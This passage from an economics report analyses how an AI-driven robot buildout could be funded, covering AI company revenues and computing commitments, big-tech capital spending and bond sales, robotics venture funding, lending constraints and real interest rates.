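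A reader of the podcast page raised a related objection about prices. Advanced AI might calculate how much wood and labor a chair requires, the reader argued, but would have more trouble finding out how much people want the chair or what would persuade them to work. This seems a minor problem at the start of a buildout, when a planner mainly needs machine tools and electricity, but it would become more serious once the factories began producing for consumers.

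Countries with weaker capital markets also have fewer investors who can risk large sums on an unproven company. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised in one day more than half of what the Chinese venture fund is supposed to attract over 20 years. An authoritarian state can order its banks to lend instead, but loans suit factories with steady sales better than they suit robot designs that may fail.

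China also depends on imported chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate by Isabel Juniewicz that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the country's total. By Binder's figure for the human brain, one H100 could control very roughly one robot, so China's whole stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents could control about 2 million robots working nonstop. That would be enough for the first factories but not for a large robot workforce. Better software or more Chinese chips could raise this limit, and stricter export controls could lower it.

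### The share of output each forecast needs

The forecast buildouts differ so much in cost that an ordinary industrial program could fund some of them, while others would need a war economy. The table compares them with the American record. All the military shares are from Labonte.

| Forecast | Spending it needs each year | Closest American precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's equation, small seed | 0.1% of US GDP | Nearly three times the CHIPS Act's yearly rate |
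| Denain and Rivière, 10 million humanoids a year | $440 billion, or 1.5% of US GDP if one country paid | The rise in military spending under Reagan, 1.3% of GDP |
| *AI 2027*, if "trillions" means $1 trillion to $3 trillion a year | 3% to 10% of US GDP | Up to the Vietnam War peak, 9.4% |
| Binder's equation, largest seed | 13% of US GDP | The Korean War peak, 14.1% |
| Todd, 1 billion robots a year at $10,000 each | $24 trillion with computing, or 23% of world output | Only the Second World War |
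| *GATE*, best level of AI investment | 24% of world output | Only the Second World War |
| Binder's sector model, half of output invested | About 30% of GDP more than now | Only the Second World War |

Private investors would provide some of this money, so a state would not have to fund the whole buildout. The comparison with military spending is also imperfect, because most of the war budget went to weapons, food and soldiers' pay. In a buildout, the money would go to machines that make more machines, so the same share of GDP would become easier to sustain as output grew.

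The investment in the last row would have to last longer than the wartime spending peak did. With a half-year construction lag, Binder's economy must keep investing half of its output for 4.3 years before electricity production doubles. The United States kept military spending near 37% of GDP for three fiscal years, and two years after the war ended it was down to 5.5%.

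## AI revenues as a source of funds

To pay for robot factories from its own revenue, an AI company needs money left over after running its existing models, developing new ones and paying for the computing it has promised to buy. In late 2026, Anthropic has little left over, and OpenAI spends far more than it earns.

### The latest accounts

| Measure | Anthropic | Basis | OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
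| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Company filing | $13.1 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Company filing | $10 billion | Investor documents, via the press |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | Company filing | $10.9 billion | Investor documents, via the press |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion, end of October | Company filing | $50 billion, end of November | Press report |
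| Cash flow | $3.45 billion left over, first half of 2026 | Company filing | $45 billion burned, forecast for 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Funds available | $146.6 billion, end of September | Company filing | More than $130 billion | Company statement |
| Spending ahead, to the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion, nearly all for computing | Company filing | About $750 billion for computing | Press report |

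Anthropic's figures are firmer because they come from the filing for its share sale. Its 2025 revenue, from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, was less than one month's sales at the October run rate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). But growth slowed from about 144% in the June quarter to 47% in the September quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The $146.6 billion includes an unused credit line and predates the share sale.

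OpenAI's filing is still confidential. Its 2025 results come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The third-quarter figures come from investor documents described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The evidence for the November run rate and the $750 billion computing bill is weaker. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile blog post, takes both from a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* gives the same run rate but credits The Guardian, and it also includes the company's statement about its $130 billion.

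A run rate scales up revenue from a short period to a full year, so a growing company's run rate is normally higher than the revenue it has already earned. Four times Anthropic's September-quarter revenue is $68 billion, while its run rate a month later was $81 billion. Four times OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter is $40 billion, while its run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion. A forecaster who treats a run rate as money already earned will overestimate the funds available.

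OpenAI's run rate also depended on whose sales it included. In September the press put it at about $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that documents for OpenAI's backers showed close to $50 billion, and that an unnamed person attributed the difference to counting gross revenue from partnerships. If a partner sells $100 of AI services and passes $40 to OpenAI, the gross method counts $100, although OpenAI can spend only $40. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later confirmed a September figure of close to $50 billion.

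### What is left after computing

Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the September quarter, according to Sacra's expense figures. Its other costs came to 45 cents, so it lost 3 cents per dollar. But some of those other costs were non-cash, such as stock compensation and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding them, other costs fall to about 27 cents, which leaves Anthropic with 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

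Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on long-lived assets. That left about $3.45 billion it could have spent on robots, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Capital spending was low because Anthropic rented most of its computing.

The computing bill covers training new models as well as serving customers. A company could raise its free cash for a while by training fewer models, but customers switch developers quickly. On one platform's data, OpenAI's share of business spending on models from OpenAI and one competitor rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. A developer that diverted its training budget to robot factories would probably lose much of the revenue it needed to build them.

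Anthropic has also committed much of its future revenue. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months of the end of September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. That is 87% of the October run rate. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of its seven main computing contracts, so it must pay even if its customers leave.

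After the first $70.7 billion, Anthropic's computing commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. If Anthropic earned $195 billion that year and its other costs stayed at 27% of revenue, it would have about $25 billion left after paying for the computing. That is just under 0.1% of US GDP, roughly the small seed in Binder's equation, which puts the first doubling more than twelve years away. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has ordered.

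OpenAI is further from having money to spare. In 2025 it had costs of about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier. It burned $8.5 billion in cash that year, much less than its $20.9 billion operating loss, according to *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). Blake also cites internal projections that OpenAI will burn about $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. If they are right, OpenAI will compete with robot builders for investors' money until the end of the decade.

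### The wage bill as a ceiling

Forecasters who expect AI revenue to pay for a buildout usually assume it will be much higher than today's sales. They start their estimates from what people earn for the work that AI might do.

Anthropic puts the economic value of knowledge workers' work at more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025, according to the filing quoted in Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*. That is almost certainly more than their wages, since all workers together earn only about $50 trillion a year, so it presumably includes some of the resulting profits. If 50% to 70% of the world's wages pay for cognitive work, cognitive workers earn $25 trillion to $35 trillion a year. This range is a guess, but it is a better ceiling than $40 trillion on what customers could save by replacing people.

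Companies have reason to make such numbers large before selling shares. Anthropic had told investors a few months earlier that its market was worth $30 trillion, a figure analysts considered as much marketing as math (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate*). Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* points out that an addressable market is not a sales forecast, and that no company expects to capture all of it. Anthropic also cites the research firm IDC's estimate that investment in AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. Spread over six years, that is less than $4 trillion a year, and much of it would go to AI's users.

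### Why AI companies would keep only part of it

Suppose a firm pays an accountant $80 for a task that AI can do with $4 of computing. A company with the only capable AI could charge $70. If two companies have equally good systems, each can win customers by undercutting the other, and the price might settle at $8. The AI company then receives a tenth of the old wage and spends half of that on computing. The firm saves $72, but may have to pass most of that on to its own customers if its competitors use the same AI.

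Wages for the task would fall too. If the accountant offered to do it for $50 to keep the work, even a company with the only capable AI would have to charge less than $50. The wage bill before automation therefore overstates what AI companies can charge afterward.

Price competition has begun, although it has cost Anthropic little so far. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 5% of second-quarter revenue. Kording and Marinescu find that the price of a given AI task halves every six months. If Anthropic had cut all its prices that fast, the loss would have been nearly 30%. The actual loss was probably smaller because customers keep moving to newer models that can do harder work. But this stops helping once AI can do the whole job. If a model already handles every task an accountant does, a company can't charge much more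 for a more intelligent one.

Scarce computing could keep the price of AI work high for longer, because developers don't have to undercut one another when customers want more work than the available chips can perform. However, chip makers and data-center owners can then raise their prices too. Anthropic, for example, pays part of its gains to suppliers when it buys expensive short-term computing.

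Extra demand could make up for lower prices, since firms would use AI for work that was never worth paying a person to do. But after a 90% price cut, customers must buy ten times as much to keep revenue unchanged. In Kording and Marinescu's model, the use of intelligence grows more slowly than its price falls, so total spending on it shrinks. AI companies could still grow for years by taking the share of this spending that now goes to human workers. After that, more of the economy's income would go to the owners of factories, power stations and mines, who might pay for much of the later buildout.

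The same AI technology could generate very different revenues depending on its price. If AI took over half of a $30 trillion cognitive wage bill, its developers would earn $1.5 trillion a year by charging a tenth of the wages replaced, or $5 trillion by charging a third.

### Projecting revenue from capability

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* ties revenue to what AI can do, so sales at OpenBrain, its fictional AI company, grow rapidly as the company's systems take over more cognitive work. The scenario's revenue figure of $35 billion for 2026 has held up well. OpenAI expects about $35 billion this year, according to Freedom Bunker, and Anthropic had already earned $33.2 billion by the end of September.

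OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion in revenue in 2027, below the scenario's disputed $140 billion. Even $105 billion would require its revenue run rate to average more than twice the November level, which had not risen since September.

This approach has an advantage over extending past sales, because a system that can suddenly do a new kind of work may find buyers much faster than the trend implies. But capability only sets an upper limit on what customers might pay. Actual sales also depend on rivals and on how quickly firms change the way they work. OpenAI's sales stalled after customers responded coolly to its newer model, GPT-6.2. Cabot Wealth, an investment newsletter, finds the customer results in Anthropic's filing impressive in software and life sciences but poor in other industries. Those other industries pay much of the wage bill, so AI companies may not capture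 it as quickly as they have captured spending on programming.

### A worked example

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose AI revenue reaches $1 trillion a year and companies have 20% of it, or $200 billion, left to spend on robots and the factories, mines and power stations that support them. This seed is about 0.7% of US GDP, taken as $30 trillion. If it stays at that level, total output doubles after 9.3 years under the seed equation with a reproduction rate of 0.6 and a capital-output ratio of 3.

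| Money for physical automation | Seed, share of GDP | First doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's free cash flow in early 2026, $6.9 billion a year | 0.02% | 14.9 years |
| The entire run-rate revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, $131 billion | 0.4% | 10.0 years |
| 20% of $1 trillion, held flat | 0.7% | 9.3 years |
| 20% of revenue that triples yearly from $1 trillion, then stays at $5 trillion | 0.7% rising to 3.3% | 7.3 years |
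| 20% of revenue that triples yearly from $1 trillion, up to Binder's ceiling | 0.7% rising to 13% | 6.1 years |
| Binder's ceiling from the start | 13% | 4.5 years |

Rapid revenue growth saves more than three years compared with a flat seed. In the 6.1-year case, the seed grows continuously and reaches 13% of GDP after 2.7 years. But 13% of GDP is $3.9 trillion, so AI companies would need revenue of $19.5 trillion if they spent 20% of it on robots. That is more than half of even the highest estimate above of the world's cognitive wage bill, and competition would make it very hard to collect. The row that stops at $5 trillion seems a more believable upper case if AI revenue is the only source. To reach the ceiling, companies would have to spend a much larger share of their revenue on robots, or investors and governments would have to add money.

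The 20% share is optimistic by today's standards, since Anthropic's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was about 21% of revenue and OpenAI's was presumably well below zero. Anthropic's computing bills will also grow far larger. If companies had only 5% of the $1 trillion left for robots, the first doubling would take 11.6 years, about 2.3 years longer than at 20%. A 25% rise in equipment prices would delay the doubling by only about four and a half months.

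Comparing the $200 billion with US GDP also makes the doubling look too early, because AI companies earn their revenue worldwide. Relative to world output of about $105 trillion, the same sum is a seed of 0.2%, and the world economy would double after 11.4 years.

All these times are counted from when funding begins and robots can do every job. The combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI would pass $1 trillion in the autumn of 2028 if it tripled every year, or in late 2029 if it doubled every year. Starting immediately with $20 billion a year would beat waiting for $200 billion a year only if the larger sum was more than 3.8 years away.

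### Would AI companies spend it on robots?

So far, AI companies have had better uses for their money than robots. In the September quarter Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, down from $2.08 in the June quarter but up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. These averages don't measure what one more dollar would earn. But Anthropic bought extra computing at a high price, which suggests that it expected computing to earn more than other investments. Under the equal-returns rule, it would put money into robots only when it expected them to earn as much as computing.

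Anthropic lists computing, infrastructure, staff, capital expenditure and acquisitions among the uses of the money from its share sale, but does not mention robots. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as closing the loop, meaning that AI would improve its own successors, and Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this will spend its spare money on chips and research rather than robots for as long as the race continues.

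The record in robotics is also modest. OpenAI closed its robotics team around 2021 because robots produced too little training data, and hired for a new one a few years later. Its startup fund led a $23.5 million investment in the robot maker 1X in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to develop AI models with Figure, which ended the partnership a year later to rely on its own models. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees programmed a robot dog, and the team that used Claude finished more of the tasks and worked faster than the team without it. These projects are evidence of interest in controlling robots, but they cost very little compared with factories.

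AI companies could still move into manufacturing if a shortage of physical equipment held back their main business. Anthropic is doing something similar with computing. It used to rent nearly all its capacity but now plans to buy some of the chips and equip data centers that other companies operate. Tully notes that such equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's cost. If a lack of electricians or power equipment delayed new data centers, Anthropic might fund robots to do that work, because each finished data center would bring in more revenue.

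An AI company needs less capital if it works through partners. It can license software to a robot maker, take a fee for each robot, and leave the factory to its partner. If a robot did $30,000 of work a year and the software fee were $5,000, most of the income would go to the robot's owner, who would also have to finance the robot. The AI company's revenue would then be a poor guide to the size of the seed, because a manufacturer with good sales prospects could borrow far more than the AI company earned in fees.

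AI companies could also pay out their profits to shareholders, who could then invest in robots themselves. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will pay no dividends, so its shareholders can raise cash only by selling their shares. Amazon owns 14.7% of the company, a stake worth about $214 billion on the first day of trading, and could sell some of it to pay for robots. That money would come from buyers in the capital markets, even though the stake's value would come from expected future AI revenue.

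## Capital markets and the record of AI and robotics financing

Four technology firms now spend about 20 times as much on data centers and other long-lived assets as venture investors put into robotics companies. The data-center boom is a useful test of how quickly investors fund a technology they believe in and what they require in return.

### Capital spending by the largest technology firms

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). In the table below, the 2025 figures are from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter 2026). The 2027 figures are analysts' consensus estimates from *KI-Anleihen*, a German market report that summarizes research by the rating agency Fitch.

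| Firm | 2025 | 2026, January guidance | 2026, October guidance | 2027, analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $132 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $299 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $322 billion |
| Microsoft | $65 billion | about $140 billion | $170 billion | $205 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $212 billion |
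| Total | $360 billion | about $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $1,038 billion |

The 2025 total is too low because Microsoft's figure covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. On a calendar basis, the four firms spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 93% more than a year earlier, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

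All four firms' spending figures rose between January and October. Microsoft's would have risen further, but in October the company cut its July figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### How the firms pay for it

In the first nine months of 2026, the four firms' operations still covered their capital spending, bringing in $498 billion, just $1.3 billion more than they spent. In the same period of 2025, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in those months of 2025. Fitzgerald finds that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

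In *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the economist Simone Lenzu dates the turning point a year earlier. Lenzu writes that America's largest technology firms first spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations in the third quarter of 2025, and that capital spending began to exceed operating cash flow late that year. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of the four largest firms, which still had about $150 billion of free cash flow over the year to June 2026. The finding may hold for operating profit, which is lower than operating cash flow because firms deduct depreciation, or for a group that includes weaker companies.

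Borrowing has grown fastest. The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that the four firms and Oracle had sold more than $370.7 billion of bonds by November 4, 2026, about a fifth of all investment-grade corporate bonds sold in the US that year. Fitch, using a narrower definition, counts $277 billion by November 11, compared with $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion annually before that. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to pay for 35% of these firms' capital spending in 2027, about the same share as in 2026. Fitch's count fits that estimate, at 36% of the five firms' expected spending for 2026, while the larger count would be 48%.

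Smaller data-center companies also borrow. Worldwide, AI-related borrowers had issued $599 billion of debt by late November 2026, up from $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Most was issued by companies with good credit ratings, and the rest was riskier bonds, bank-arranged loans and private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. A Federal Reserve measure is higher, at more than $680 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

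Leasing lets a technology firm use a data center that someone else has paid for. Funds managed by BlackRock hold 80% of a $14 billion project in El Paso and Meta holds the other 20%, according to The Tribune's *Meta targets up to USD 95 billion in capital offerings*. According to Fitzgerald, Meta pays a fifth of the expected $41 billion total cost of projects in Texas and Louisiana, then rents the buildings from 2028 and 2029. A firm's commitments to future payments can be much larger than its current spending. Alphabet has $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that haven't started and similar obligations. Together, these are more than five times its capital spending for 2026.

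The firms are also selling shares. Meta has raised its planned offering to $97.5 billion, and Alphabet increased its own to $84.75 billion in June, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Up to $60 billion of Meta's total would come from gradual sales starting in 2027 at the earliest. Nvidia, which sells chips to Meta, plans to buy $3 billion of Meta's shares, so some of its money will probably come back as revenue.

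Investors are demanding higher yields on AI companies' bonds. A Meta bond sold in November and due in 2056 yielded 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, a premium about 0.9 points higher than on a similar Meta bond in April, according to a second report, *KI-Anleihen*. Investors are much more worried about CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing. Its 9.625% bond fell to about 75 cents on the dollar, so a new buyer earns almost 13% a year in interest alone if the company keeps paying.

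Seed investment at Binder's ceiling of about $4 trillion a year would require far more than this. Companies, banks and governments worldwide sold $6.61 trillion of bonds in roughly the first ten months of 2026, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). At that pace, a buildout funded entirely by bonds would take up half of the world's yearly bond sales, many of which presumably only replace older debt.

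### What the spending implies about expected profits

Wachter and Wachter infer what technology firms believe about AI from what they spend on it, an approach economists call revealed preference. Someone who pays $5 for a coffee shows that it is worth at least $5 to them. Similarly, a firm that invests billions in AI shows that it expects enough profit to justify the cost.

In their model, output depends on capital K and productivity z:

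Y = z^(1−α) K^α

Firms add capital until the last dollar invested earns only the required return plus depreciation. Under this rule, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so a firm that wants 2.7 times as much capital must believe that productivity has risen by the same factor.

In 2022 the four firms and Oracle spent $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the capital wears out each year, which gives a starting stock of $620 billion. From 2024 through 2027, the firms' actual and expected investment is $2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor m, the firms first expand the stock to m times its old size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. With the first year's replacement included, that costs

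620 × (m − 1 + 0.25 + 0.75m) = 2,452

and m is about 2.7. The 2027 estimate alone is 44% of the total, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, m would be about 2.4.

Under the paper's assumptions, the investments lose money if productivity has risen by less than this. Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately". Bankruptcy seems a remote risk for Alphabet or Microsoft, given how much cash their existing businesses bring in. The danger is greater for companies with more debt and smaller profits. In October, insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years cost a record 3.3% of the insured amount per year, and insuring CoreWeave's debt has since cost about 13%.

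The most obvious objection is that managers may be herding, or copying one another's optimism. Their spending would then be evidence of what they believe, but not of whether they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and mention the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s as an example of the same mistake.

Firms that see a good chance of a breakthrough next year may also be buying computing as an option, to have it ready even if AI isn't much more productive yet. The paper mostly excludes this motive by assuming that, until 2028, firms see almost no chance of a further jump. But the motive could be strong, since under the paper's own formula an even chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump raises the desired capital stock by 78%. If firms already expect those odds, a productivity rise of only about 1.5-fold would explain their spending.

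Some of the spending is probably defensive. A company might invest $200 billion to protect $50 billion of yearly profit that a rival would otherwise take, which could be sensible for the company without adding anything to the industry's profits. Wachter and Wachter discuss a related problem, in which several firms each build for a market that only one can win. They recalculate m for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor, and get values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the formula still assumes that each firm expands only when its capital has become more productive.

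Managers could also be too cautious, in which case 2.7 would be too low. The number seems most useful as a measure of how much has to go right. It has few implications for robots, because the paper assumes the boom doesn't affect the rest of the economy.

The paper's scenarios for later years are more relevant to a buildout. They assume a 50% chance of another productivity jump in 2029 and again in 2030. If neither comes (a 25% probability), AI investment settles at $441 billion a year, well under half of the 2027 estimate, even though the first jump was real. If both come, it settles at about $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of US GDP.

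A fall to $441 billion could help or hurt robot makers. Electrical-equipment suppliers and construction crews would have spare capacity, and investors would be looking for new investments. But lenders who had lost money on data centers might be slow to lend to another AI-related industry. Fitch expects AI capital spending to peak in 2027 and thinks companies may reassess their budgets for 2028 and 2029, when several forecasts assume robot factories will need funding.

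### What earlier booms reached and how they ended

US telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The five firms' capital spending reached 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter expect 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. These ratios are approximate because the firms spend part of the money abroad.

The telecom boom ended when demand failed to justify the capacity companies had built. Lenzu adds that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was right that information technology was raising the economy's productive capacity, but that the dot-com crash came anyway. Investors in a robot buildout could likewise be right about the technology and still pay too much too early. An early loss of outside funding causes little delay in Binder's equation, but a robot industry that was still losing money would have no profits to reinvest.

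Wachter and Wachter consider American railroads the closest precedent and measure their growth in miles of track. The network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, doubling roughly every nine and a half years, and peaked at 254,000 miles in 1916. Cars and highways eventually took much of its traffic, and by 2020 the network had lost about 63% of its peak mileage.

Miles of track are a poor measure of how railroad investors did, since many of the companies went bankrupt. Their tracks stayed in use under new owners, and robot factories and power stations could outlast their first owners too. But much of the money in the current boom has bought equipment that won't last as long. About 65% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years.

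### The money going into robotics

Venture investors put $9.9 billion into robotics start-ups worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Crunchbase data in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. The four technology firms made more than $210 billion in capital expenditures in the same quarter, about 21 times as much.

These two totals measure different things. The robotics figure is money raised rather than spent, and start-ups will use much of it for salaries and software. It probably includes funding for machines that would do little for a buildout, such as delivery robots, and it leaves out what carmakers, technology firms and listed robot makers spend from their own budgets. If Tesla spent the full $10 billion upper estimate for its Texas robot plant in a single year, the ratio would fall to about 17.

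The technology firms' total includes more than data centers. Amazon spent about $28 billion of its $79 billion in the quarter outside its cloud division, and some of that presumably went to warehouse automation. But the total leaves out data-center builders such as CoreWeave and xAI.

The next table treats each total as if it were seed investment and assumes a US GDP of $30 trillion. The time from the start of funding to the first doubling comes from Binder's equation, with a reproduction rate of 0.6 and a capital-output ratio of 3.

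| Money, at a yearly rate | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP | First doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of robotics venture funding | $8 billion | 0.03% | 14.7 years |
| All robotics venture funding | $40 billion | 0.13% | 12.0 years |
| The same plus $10 billion from Tesla | $50 billion | 0.17% | 11.7 years |
| The four firms' capital spending in 2026 | $730 billion | 2.4% | 7.2 years |

The first row is probably the most realistic, because only money that buys machines and factories counts as seed investment. The four firms have no reason now to move their whole capital budget from data centers to robot factories and their suppliers. Even if they did, the first doubling would come almost three years later than at Binder's ceiling.

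Robotics funding has grown 2.3-fold in a year. At that rate, it would pass 1% of US GDP in early 2029, but a single year is weak evidence of a trend. Venture funding for AI as a whole has grown faster, reaching $495.5 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, 2.8 times the amount a year earlier, according to CB Insights data in Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic received $227 billion of this.

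According to National Law Review's *Q3 2026*, 27 companies received about a third of global venture funding in the third quarter, and several prominent firms have put plans to list their shares on hold. The concentration of funding makes venture money look easier to get than it is for most companies. Delayed listings also leave early investors with less to put into new robot makers, because they usually get their money back when a company lists or a larger firm buys it.

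Goldman Sachs bankers expect the next wave of AI investment to reach factories, mines and utilities, according to Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy*. One of them says many manufacturing executives expect production lines to rely on far more robots than people in ten years. Bankers earn fees on investment deals, so their enthusiasm isn't strong evidence. The bank's estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI infrastructure investment from 2026 to 2031 covers computing, data centers and power, but not robot factories.

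The power supply built for data centers could still help an industrial buildout, because factories could use the electricity if data centers later needed less. The unit costs in *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) imply that each new megawatt takes roughly $22 million of computing equipment, $15 million of data-center construction and $2.5 million of power generation. Power is therefore about 6% of the $765 billion that the paper estimates for 2026, or nearly $50 billion, which is more than the annual rate of robotics venture funding.

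### What would bring in large-scale lending

Binder assumes that investment in physical automation will rise sharply once robots can do most jobs. If a robot earned back its price in six weeks, its owner would hardly need to borrow. But borrowing would matter a great deal if payback took one to three years, which seems more likely once owners compete.

Lenders would first need proof that a robot makes money for an ordinary customer. That means records of hours worked, repairs, supervision and mistakes, preferably from buyers with no stake in the robot maker. Orders from curious companies or from the manufacturer itself are much weaker evidence. The records take time to build, because nobody can show that a robot lasts two years until some have worked that long.

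A lender also has to know what it could recover if the borrower stopped paying. Banks can estimate the resale value of a truck because thousands change hands every month, but humanoid robots have no comparable market. If a bank will lend 80% of a robot's price, a company with $1 billion of its own can buy $5 billion of robots. At 30%, it can buy about $1.4 billion. The higher loan share multiplies the money for robots by 3.5, which brings the first doubling forward by about two years if the seed is small.

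Rapid progress could make robots harder to finance, because existing models lose value when better ones appear. AI chips already have this problem. Lee and Greenbaum put a chip's useful life at four to six years, but a new generation can make it uneconomic sooner. In their example, an owner writes down a $50,000 chip by $10,000 a year. If the chip becomes obsolete after three years, the owner still has $20,000 on its books for value that no longer exists. Some data centers less than two years old may already lack the power and cooling that the next chips need.

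Older chips have held their value fairly well, however, because many tasks don't need the newest model. Rental prices suggest useful lives of five years or more, although Lee and Greenbaum note that those prices may only reflect the current shortage. Owners could likewise move old robots to less demanding work, such as carrying boxes, after newer ones took over assembly. Makers could also reduce the risk by selling new hands or software for existing robots.

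Mines and power stations are easier to finance because they keep their value for longer. Lee and Greenbaum give power infrastructure a life of 25 years or more. By Binder's figures, most of the capital in a buildout would be of this kind. Lenders could therefore fund much of it without judging whether one robot is better than another, though they would still have to believe that the factories would need the power.

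Long-term contracts can make up for uncertain resale value. Investors in Meta's data centers rely partly on Meta's promise to pay rent regardless of chip prices. A large carmaker could do the same for robots by agreeing to pay for a minimum number of robot hours each year. A robot company could then borrow on the strength of the carmaker's credit. The carmaker would take on the risk that the robots performed worse than expected, so it would probably want to test them for some time before signing.

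Shareholders can fund a company earlier than lenders because they gain much more if it succeeds. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares while it was still losing money, and a robot maker with convincing results might also raise large sums. Bond financing can grow quickly too. By Fitch's count, the five technology firms' bond sales rose from under $50 billion in 2024 to $277 billion in 2026, but those firms already had profitable businesses and good credit ratings.

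Suppose shareholders put 0.2% of US GDP a year into robot factories for the first two years, and lenders then help raise total funding to 1%. Under the seed equation, the first doubling comes after 10 years, compared with 8.7 years if the full 1% is available from the start.

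## Real interest rates as a signal and a constraint

People save less when they expect to be much richer later, which pushes up real interest rates. If most people expected robots to multiply their incomes within twenty years, long-term real rates would already be high. In May 2026, however, inflation-protected US government bonds paid only about 2% a year above inflation (Etzioni 2026, *Wall Street is quietly betting on AI to beat inflation*). Economists disagree about whether such a low rate is evidence against an industrial buildout. Once a buildout began, high rates would also limit which projects investors could afford, especially slow ones such as power stations.

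### Why expected growth raises interest rates

Suppose a family spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $130,000 next year. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what the family already spends, a dollar next year is worth 77 cents to it now. Slight impatience lowers that to 76 cents. The family would then lend a dollar only if it got back at least $1.31, and it would borrow at any rate below 31%. If every family expected the same growth, they would all try to borrow and nobody would lend until the rate reached 31%.

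In symbols, c₀ is spending now, c₁ is spending a year later and r is the real interest rate. Time preference, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later, and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. A family has no reason to save more or less when

c₀^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ) · c₁^(−γ)

The left side is the value of spending one more dollar today. The right side is the value of lending that dollar and spending the proceeds a year later. Taking logarithms, and writing g for the growth rate of consumption, gives

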